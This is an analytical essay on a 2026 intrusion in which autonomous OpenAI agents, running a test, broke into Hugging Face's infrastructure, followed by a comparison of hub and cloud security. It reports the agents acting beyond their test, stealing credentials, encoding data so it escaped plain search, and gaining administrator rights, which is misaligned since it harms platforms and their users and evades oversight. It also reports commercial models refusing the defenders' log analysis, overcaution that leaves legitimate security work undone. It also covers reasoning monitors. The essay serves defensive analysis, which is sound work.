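The published summaries disagree about the cause. noze writes that several monitoring tools produced signals but nothing combined them during the attack. Hatagale writes that the system did combine them and failed only to escalate the result. Hatagale's version fits Hugging Face's first notice better. The difference matters in practice because a company can correct a paging rule in an afternoon but may need months to improve how its monitoring connects events.

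The agents ran their first command on a worker at 16:07 UTC and gained administrator rights at 22:43. A responder alerted at the first command would have had more than six and a half hours to shut down the workers before the agents gained those rights. The file read had happened over eleven hours before the first command. Both the file read and the first command fell on a Saturday, when a company that relies on staff noticing an alert may react slowly. Hugging Face cut off the agents' network access on Monday 13 July, and the last recovered action is from 14:14 UTC.

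Rob T. Lee, writing for the security training company SANS, adds that the individual probes fell below the level at which staff would normally investigate. A post-mortem that Lee helped write and Hugging Face's team reviewed recommends planting false credentials and decoy systems. No legitimate program has a reason to use these, so a single attempt is a clear sign of an intruder, even amid heavy activity. Decoys seem well suited to this kind of attack because the agents tried almost every credential they found.

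### Analysis with GLM-5.2

To investigate, Hugging Face had to work out what thousands of automated actions had done. It first gave the logs to commercial language models, but Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable refused much of the work. The logs contained real attack commands, and the models' safety rules could not distinguish a defender analysing an attack from an attacker carrying one out.

Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download. Hugging Face ran the model on its own machines, so the stolen credentials in the logs did not go to an outside provider. It said the model helped investigators do in hours what would normally have taken days.

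The analysis also changed the response. The agents had encoded much of their data, so a plain search of the logs found only about a quarter of the exposed secrets that investigators found after decoding it. A company that relied on the plain search would have left the remaining credentials usable.

Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an attack. It says it is not arguing against safety measures on commercial models. Providers could also loosen restrictions for verified security teams, but Lee argues in a post for SANS that an exception process is no substitute for a model the team has already tested. That seems right for urgent work, because applying for special access might take longer than the attack.

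### Finding out who was responsible

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing which model had carried it out. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, an OpenAI monitoring tool raised an alert about a related test. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company again.

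By then Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI had found, and had come across the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation. These matches connected the two cases, and OpenAI announced its models' involvement on 21 July. Hugging Face had contained the attack a week before it learned who was behind it, which shows why a platform's response can't depend on a warning from the attacker's developer.

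OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of models' reasoning. It claims that the extended monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Such monitoring would help only with attacks by OpenAI's own models.

### What Hugging Face repaired

Hugging Face listed its first repairs on 16 July. It closed the flaws in dataset processing, removed the agents' access, rebuilt the compromised nodes and replaced the affected credentials. It also began replacing other secrets as a precaution, introduced stricter admission controls and changed its alerts so that a serious one pages a responder within minutes, any day of the week. The company hired outside investigators, informed law enforcement and advised users to replace their tokens.

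According to SANS, Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies, more than the first notice suggested. The agents had left behind pieces of benchmark code that investigators could not tell apart from real malware, so rebuilding a suspect machine was safer than trying to prove that every file on it was harmless.

These repairs address most of the weaknesses. They close the processing flaws, block pods from reaching the metadata service, and tighten the cluster's rules for new pods. The 16 July list includes replacing stolen credentials but does not mention giving each cluster its own administrator credential, which would limit the damage from another theft.

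User tokens have changed least. By November 2026 Hugging Face had not announced an end to tokens with broad permissions, so a token in a public dataset could give a stranger the same kind of access as in July. The main details published later concern the attacker's side and come from OpenAI's technical report and Redwood Research's investigation.

### Why many unlikely attempts can succeed

Most of the agents' actions failed. Suppose each attempt to get past a barrier has a 1 in 5,000 chance of success, and every attempt is independent of the others. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

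1 − (1 − 1/5,000)ⁿ.

An attacker who makes 200 attempts succeeds with a probability of

1 − 0.9998²⁰⁰ ≈ 4%.

With 17,600 attempts, the number of actions that investigators recovered, the probability is

1 − 0.9998¹⁷⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 97%.

A persistent program will probably find a weakness that a company could reasonably expect a patient human to miss, even though the barrier is the same.

By the same arithmetic, adding barriers makes the attack less likely to succeed. Suppose the attacker has to get past five barriers in turn, each with the same 1 in 5,000 chance per attempt, and moves on as soon as it passes one. It then needs at least five successes in its 17,600 attempts, and its chance of getting through falls from 97% to about 28%. Making a single barrier ten times stronger would reduce that chance to about 30%.

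Real attempts are not independent. The agents shared what they learned, so one success made others more likely. After one agent found the 14 user tokens, the rest did not have to search for them. Agents in separate tests also exploited the same file-reading flaw and passed on the credentials it revealed.

Failures are also connected, because if a system has no flaw of a certain kind, every attempt to exploit one fails for the same reason. The 1 in 5,000 figure is based on treating success as luck, but much of the uncertainty is about whether a weakness exists at all. Fixing a weakness reduces the chance of exploiting it to zero, however many attempts follow. When defenders react, a change such as shutting down the dataset loader can make many attempts fail at once.

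In many of the 17,600 actions, agents were reading files, sending messages or organising what they had found, rather than trying to break through anything. Investigators grouped the actions into about 6,280 clusters. If each cluster counted as one attempt, the probability in the first example would fall from 97% to about 72%. The calculation shows why persistence matters, but not how likely this intrusion was.

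### An ordinary failure or a new threat?

Most of the weaknesses were familiar. noze argues that the intrusion depended on identities rather than flaws in code, and blames an administrator credential with too much power, a readable signing key and a network key stored where a workload could reach it. Intelliway says none of the techniques were new. Security engineers already knew how to defend against all of them, and Wiz had warned Hugging Face about one of the weaknesses two years earlier.

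Intelliway sells security monitoring, so it has an interest in how companies interpret the incident. But Hugging Face reached a similar conclusion about its own systems, writing that a capable human attacker could have found and exploited the same flaws. That admission is against its interest, since a company looks better after a break-in if nobody could have foreseen the attack.

Others think the agents changed the threat. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) describes the attack as one of the first documented cases in which an AI agent drove a cyberattack instead of assisting a person. *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, who saw no malicious intent by OpenAI but called it "mind-blowing" that everything had happened autonomously. In *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent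 Intrusion*, Willison (2026) concludes that without extra safeguards, the best models "will find an exploit if there is one to be found."

That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. The agents failed against many of Hugging Face's controls, and nobody knows how many other flaws they missed. Dubach also notes that one unusual test, with capable models and reduced safeguards, does not show how often agents will behave like this. OpenAI's later experiments support this caution, because its models' tendency to attack outside systems during the test fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the instructions and software that customers normally get.

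A criminal could, however, avoid those safeguards by using a model with downloadable weights. These models are only some months behind the best commercial ones, and users can remove many of their restrictions. OpenAI expects attackers to adopt groups of agents and calls this a credible near-term threat. Hugging Face therefore has to defend against such attacks whether or not OpenAI's products would carry them out.

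The strongest evidence that the threat has changed is how much work the agents created for the defenders. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face explaining that the successful attempts were buried among thousands that failed. Staff could not reconstruct the events by hand. Hugging Face concluded that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders." A human team might have found the same route, but trying so many alternatives over a weekend would have taken many skilled people.

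The ordinary-failure view is the better-supported explanation of why the agents got in, because almost every stage had a known control that would have blocked it or made it much less harmful. The agents' speed and persistence matter more for how a platform sets its priorities. A company with time to fix only five of its twenty minor weaknesses has usually chosen the five that look worst individually. In this intrusion, a setting that accepted the wrong kind of value, a storage driver with an unnecessary permission and a misconfigured connector were dangerous mainly in combination. Platforms therefore need to look for chains of weaknesses and break them at several points.

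Bruce Schneier asked on his blog, Schneier on Security, why the US authorities were not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. He compared the incident to the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped the lab. A reader replied that prosecutors had been able to prove intent in the Morris case, whereas OpenAI's conduct looked more like recklessness. If the reader is right, platforms can't count on criminal law to deter similar careless tests.

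## Comparison with general cloud providers

Hugging Face runs on machines that it rents from cloud companies. In 2024 it described its infrastructure as several Kubernetes clusters spread over multiple regions and cloud providers. Its customers therefore depend on a cloud company for the physical machines and on Hugging Face for most of what runs on them. After the July 2026 intrusion, customers might wonder whether their models would be safer with Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

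### Who secures what

Cloud providers publish shared responsibility models, which divide security duties between the provider and the customer. The Amazon Web Services (AWS) document *Security in Amazon SageMaker AI inference optimization* distinguishes security "of" the cloud from security "in" the cloud. AWS protects the infrastructure, and customers protect what they put on it.

How the provider and customer divide security work depends on the service. For a finished product such as its Copilot assistant, Microsoft runs and secures everything from the model to the application. On Azure AI, where customers build their own applications, Microsoft secures the underlying services but shares responsibility for designing, tuning and integrating the model. A company that rents a plain virtual machine does most of this work itself.

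When a hub runs on rented machines, the cloud provider is a third party that shares responsibility for security. Databricks (2023) shows how to describe this arrangement. Its table divides duties among Google Cloud, the customer and Databricks, which sells data-processing software that runs on other companies' clouds. Databricks' duties include limiting what its staff can access and storing customers' secrets safely. CoreWeave's *What is a Shared Responsibility Model?* has a similar table for a cloud company that specialises in AI. Hugging Face's security page for Inference Endpoints lists protections but has no such table.

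For the complaint-sorting model, the division would look roughly like this:

| Task | Rented virtual machine | Cloud's own AI service | Hub on a rented cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure the physical machines and hypervisor | Cloud | Cloud | Cloud |
| Secure the operating system and cluster | Customer | Cloud | Hub |
| Update the software that loads the model | Customer | Cloud and customer | Mostly the hub |
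| Limit the credentials a workload can read | Customer | Cloud sets the default, customer can narrow it | Hub |
| Choose a trustworthy model | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Decide who may send requests | Customer | Customer | Customer |

Customers can easily overlook the duties they share with a provider. Google Cloud, for example, releases new versions of its ready-made containers when someone finds a flaw, but customers have to make sure their services use the latest version.

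The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) aims to prevent such gaps by giving every component exactly one accountable party. It puts Hugging Face Enterprise in the same category as Google's Vertex AI, Azure AI and Amazon Bedrock, which offers models from several companies. But its table marks responsibility for most layers of these platforms as shared.

The metadata-service weakness that Wiz found in 2024 shows why it can be hard to name a single accountable party. Amazon could have chosen a safer default, and Hugging Face could have changed the setting, but Hugging Face's customers could do neither.

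### Six points of comparison

| Criterion | General clouds | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation boundary | AWS documents it in detail for virtual machines; Google's and Microsoft's AI responsibility guides do not specify one | Undisclosed in the documentation for Endpoints, Spaces and Jobs |
| Default network and identity settings | Customers can tighten them, but some AI services start with broad permissions | Customers control who can call an Endpoint, but not the permissions of Hugging Face's own workers |
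| Untrusted files | Mainly contained | Scanned and labelled, and contained to an undisclosed degree |
| Certifications | SOC 2, ISO 27001 and FedRAMP for many services | SOC 2 Type 2 |
| Bug bounty | Google and Microsoft publish rules and rewards | Researchers ask to join by email |
| Incident reports | Outside researchers published most of the flaws discussed below | A detailed public timeline of the July intrusion |

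AWS has published an unusual amount about how it separates virtual machines. Its Nitro System, launched in 2017, combines special hardware with a small hypervisor. AWS says the design prevents even its own staff from reading customers' data. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* says that different customers' virtual machines never share certain fast memory inside the processor. This prevents some timing attacks between virtual machines.

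AWS has also mathematically proved that part of the hypervisor works as intended. A test checks a program on particular inputs, while a proof of this kind covers every possible input and state in a mathematical model of the program. Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, describes four proved properties:

- No unauthorised party can read or change a virtual machine's private data.
- Each verified operation does what its specification requires.
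- The code never fails with an error while it runs.
- The code never reads or writes memory it should not.

The proofs cover the operations for starting, running and shutting down a virtual machine. They assume that the hardware and the compiler, which translates the source code into machine instructions, work correctly. The verified component was first released for machines with AWS's Graviton5 processors, so older machines do not automatically have it.

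According to AWS (2026), the security company NCC Group reviewed Nitro's design in 2023 and affirmed all of AWS's claims. AWS has written the limits on its staff's access into its service terms, which makes them legally binding. Saidi says AWS plans to let third parties inspect the verified component's source code and proofs.

Nitro separates virtual machines, so it does not protect a hub's customers from each other when their containers share a virtual machine. AWS treats that machine as belonging to a single customer, the hub. The hub can use Nitro to separate its customers by giving each one its own virtual machine, or it can add another boundary with Amazon's Firecracker or Google's gVisor, both open source.

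### Default permissions and risky files

The general cloud providers' managed AI services look less well protected than their virtual machines. When a customer deployed an AI agent on Vertex AI, which Google now calls Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, Google gave the agent a default identity. Unit 42's *Double Agents* reports that a malicious agent could use this identity to read every file in the customer's Google Cloud storage for that project. It could also download restricted container images that belonged to Google.

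Two controls limited the damage. The identity had no permission to open the customer's email or documents, although its token would have allowed this if someone had granted the permission. Google told the researchers that separate controls prevented the identity from changing production images, so an attacker could not have used it to infect other customers.

Google responded by documenting the default identity more clearly and advising customers to replace it with one that has only the permissions their agent needs. *Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026) reports two more cases on Vertex AI in which default settings let a user with few permissions take over a more powerful identity.

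Hugging Face made a similar mistake by letting its dataset workers read credentials they did not need. A Google customer who knows about the problem can supply an identity with fewer permissions, but a Hugging Face customer cannot change what a dataset worker may read.

A cloud customer usually supplies their own code, so the provider concentrates on containing it. Hugging Face also passes users' files on to strangers, so it scans and labels them. Clouds use risky file formats too. For example, Unit 42 found that Google's service stored customers' agents as pickle files.

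### What certifications and public reports add

CoSAI gives three examples of certifications that an AI platform should maintain: SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001 and FedRAMP. ISO 27001 is an international standard for how an organisation identifies and manages security risks, and FedRAMP is the US government's programme for approving cloud services that federal agencies use. Hugging Face has SOC 2 Type 2. AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure have all three for many of their services, but customers still have to check that the certification covers the service they want.

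In July 2026, Hugging Face's documentation listed SOC 2 Type 2 and compliance with European data-protection law, but not ISO 27001 or FedRAMP. The user Synergyglobal asked about ISO 27001 in the company's forum thread *Does Hugging Face have ISO/IEC 27001?* because their employer was considering the platform. One reply was "Seems not", and another referred them to the security team's email address.

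Whether a platform is certified does not reliably show how secure it is. Hugging Face listed its SOC 2 certification in the same month that OpenAI's agents gained administrator rights on two of its clusters. An auditor can confirm that a company has a process for managing credentials without noticing that several clusters share a credential. Certifications are more useful to a buyer who needs evidence of basic procedures and cannot inspect the provider's systems.

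Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, test the systems more directly. In 2024 Hugging Face described its programme as robust, but researchers who had found a flaw had to ask about joining. Published rules would probably attract more researchers, because they would know in advance what they may test and how much a report pays.

Hugging Face does well on public incident reports. It announced the July intrusion within days of containing it, and its later technical timeline was 23 pages long when Forlini printed it. Other platforms can use the details to look for the same weaknesses in their own systems.

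### The clouds' own record

The large clouds have also had flaws that let one customer reach another. Two of the best known, ChaosDB and Azurescape, affected Microsoft's Azure in 2021. Attacking Cloud Service Providers' *AI/ML Services Attack Surface*, a chapter of a security course, links ChaosDB to the notebook feature of Azure's Cosmos DB database and groups Azurescape with escapes from Kubernetes workloads.

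The same notebook feature had another flaw, called CosMiss. The service did not check who was requesting a notebook, so anyone who knew its identifier could read it, change it and run code in it. Microsoft had not treated these identifiers as secrets. It fixed the flaw in two days by requiring a login token.

Several managed AI services have had flaws as well, although many of these stayed within one customer's account:

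| Service | What went wrong | Who was exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon SageMaker notebooks | An attacker could take over a notebook's identity | The account that owned the notebook |
| Amazon Bedrock agents | A set-up tool gave each agent overly broad permissions | Other agents in the same account |
| Vertex AI agents | The default identity was too powerful | The customer's own storage and some restricted Google software |
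| Vertex AI and Azure AI Foundry catalogues | They listed models whose names strangers could register | Customers who deployed those models |
| Vertex AI model uploads | An attacker could hijack an upload | Other customers |

The first two rows come from *Attacking Cloud Service Providers*, and Unit 42 published the flaw in model uploads in June 2026. That flaw and CosMiss are the most serious for this comparison because they crossed the boundary between customers. A flaw that lets one of a company's agents interfere with another can still seriously harm that company, but it doesn't endanger the cloud's other customers.

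Most of these failures involved broad permissions, missing identity checks or too much trust in names, and Hugging Face has had all three. None of the reports describes an attacker breaking through a hypervisor. AWS therefore has a good case that its virtual machines provide a stronger boundary than anything Hugging Face has disclosed. The evidence is much weaker for the broader claim that a cloud's managed AI services are safer than a hub's.

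### Why counting flaws does not settle the question

It might seem simple to count each provider's published flaws and choose the one with the fewest. But the number of published flaws depends on how hard people look and how much they report, as well as on how many flaws exist:

published flaws = existing flaws × share that researchers find × share of those that someone publishes.

Suppose a cloud has 200 services with 40 serious flaws between them. Researchers find half of these and publish 80% of what they find, so the public learns of

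40 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 16 flaws.

A hub has 5 services with 10 serious flaws. Fewer researchers study it, so they find only 20% of the flaws and publish half of those:

10 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 1 flaw.

The cloud has 16 times as many published flaws as the hub, but the hub has ten times as many flaws per service (2 versus 0.2), so its customers would be wrong to feel safer. If the hub then started a generous bug bounty, its published total would probably rise while its security improved.

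A count of flaws also gives a flaw that exposes a single notebook the same weight as one that exposes every customer. It leaves out how long each flaw existed and whether anyone exploited it. Even a rate per customer would be hard to interpret, because a company with a confidential model has much more to lose than a student with a public demonstration.

A better comparison would have the same independent team test each service with the same access and time, then test the fixes. Wiz came closest with its work on Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core, but it did not set out to rank them, and that series did not test the three large clouds' AI services. Until someone runs such a comparison, buyers can compare the type of boundary, the default permissions and the time a provider takes to fix a reported flaw.

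### How cloud catalogues differ from open hubs

Cloud companies also offer catalogues of ready-made models, such as Google's Model Garden and the one in Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Anyone can open a Hugging Face account and publish a model within minutes, while a cloud catalogue has fewer publishers and the provider decides which models to list. This makes it harder to get a fake OpenAI model into the catalogue, but unusual research models may never appear there either.

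The review before listing can be narrower than customers expect. Saraf and Balassiano noted that Google's green check mark covered only whether a model could run. A review also becomes outdated if the catalogue later downloads different files stored under the same name. The provider could avoid this by keeping its own copy of the files it reviewed, or by checking their hashes at every deployment.

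Cloud providers' model catalogues usually deploy a model inside the customer's cloud account, where the customer can set the model's network access and permissions. This helps protect other customers, but it puts a malicious model closer to the data of the customer who chose it. On Azure, a test model by Saraf and Balassiano received the permissions of the customer's endpoint, which gave them a foothold in the customer's environment.

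A company that deploys the complaint-sorting model from a catalogue should therefore give it access only to the complaints. If the model ran on Hugging Face's machines instead, a malicious version would start further from the company's other systems, but the company would have to rely on Hugging Face's isolation.

### Should hubs meet cloud standards?

In 2024 Wiz argued that companies hosting AI models need regulation and security practices similar to those for public clouds, on the grounds that both do the same job. This is convincing for services that run strangers' code on shared machines, such as Spaces or Jobs. *Attacking Cloud Service Providers* describes managed AI platforms as shared computing "with a thin AI veneer". The claim is less convincing for a hub that only stores files.

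The argument also depends on the assumption that a failure at a hub can do as much harm as one at a cloud provider. Much of a hub's content is public, so an intruder gains little by reading it. But hubs also hold private models and customers' credentials, and a change to a popular public model could affect more people than the theft of a private one. The July intrusion and Wiz's tests suggest that serious harm is possible.

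SOC 2 certification did not prevent the July intrusion, but using separate virtual machines, giving identities narrower permissions and blocking access to the metadata service would each have stopped or limited part of it. The case for requiring these cloud security practices is therefore stronger than the case for requiring more certifications.

Hubs have their best objections to the last premise, that the benefits justify the cost. Hugging Face has already called its precautions for pickle files a burden on its staff. A free service has no fees to pay for stronger isolation, and a large increase in cost could push out students and small laboratories first.

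For applications that use ordinary processors, though, the extra cost might be modest. Suppose a hub runs 20,000 free applications at once and moves each into its own microVM, which needs an additional 128 megabytes of memory. That adds up to 2,560 gigabytes. At $5 per gigabyte a month, the memory would cost

2,560 × $5 = $12,800 a month,

or 64 cents per application. Engineers' time would add to this, especially during the change. Dedicated GPUs are far more expensive, so a hub might reasonably give free users longer waiting times in exchange for using a whole GPU one at a time.

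Cloud standards would make hubs less open if they required someone to approve every model, because new designs often come with unfamiliar code. Isolation has the opposite effect, because the better a platform contains a model, the less it needs to know about the author before running it.

Security requirements for a hub should depend on what it does. Any hub that runs strangers' code should isolate tenants with more than a container, give each workload only the credentials it needs, and disclose the type of isolation it uses. A hub that only stores files could have lighter requirements, such as scanning uploads and protecting accounts. FedRAMP approval would make sense for a hub that sells to US federal agencies, but not for a university's collection of public models.

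### When much of the field depends on one hub

Expensive requirements could also mean that fewer companies can run a hub, and the field already depends heavily on Hugging Face, which calls its Hub "the reference AI platform for open ML". Google's and Microsoft's catalogues both include models from the Hub, and Saraf and Balassiano found that Kaggle offers thousands of them. A company that switches to one of these competitors may therefore still be loading files that came from Hugging Face.

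Software that downloads a model every time it starts may stop working if the Hub goes offline. If an attacker changes a popular model, the change can reach several catalogues before anyone notices. The July intrusion showed how far an attacker could get into the platform that distributes these models.

One main hub also has security advantages. When Hugging Face blocks a malicious model, it protects everyone who would have downloaded it there. Twenty small hubs would each need scanners, moderators and people to respond to incidents at weekends, and some would probably handle security worse. Moving everything to a large cloud provider would still leave users dependent on the few cloud companies that Hugging Face itself relies on.

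Companies can reduce their dependence on the Hub without leaving it by keeping a private copy of each important model, recording its hash and testing that their software still works when the Hub is unavailable. Because a private copy remains after Hugging Face removes the original, someone has to check it against new warnings. Universities or public bodies could maintain independent copies of the most widely used models for everyone else. If the original authors signed their files, users could check a copy from any of these sources, even while the Hub was offline or under an attacker's control.
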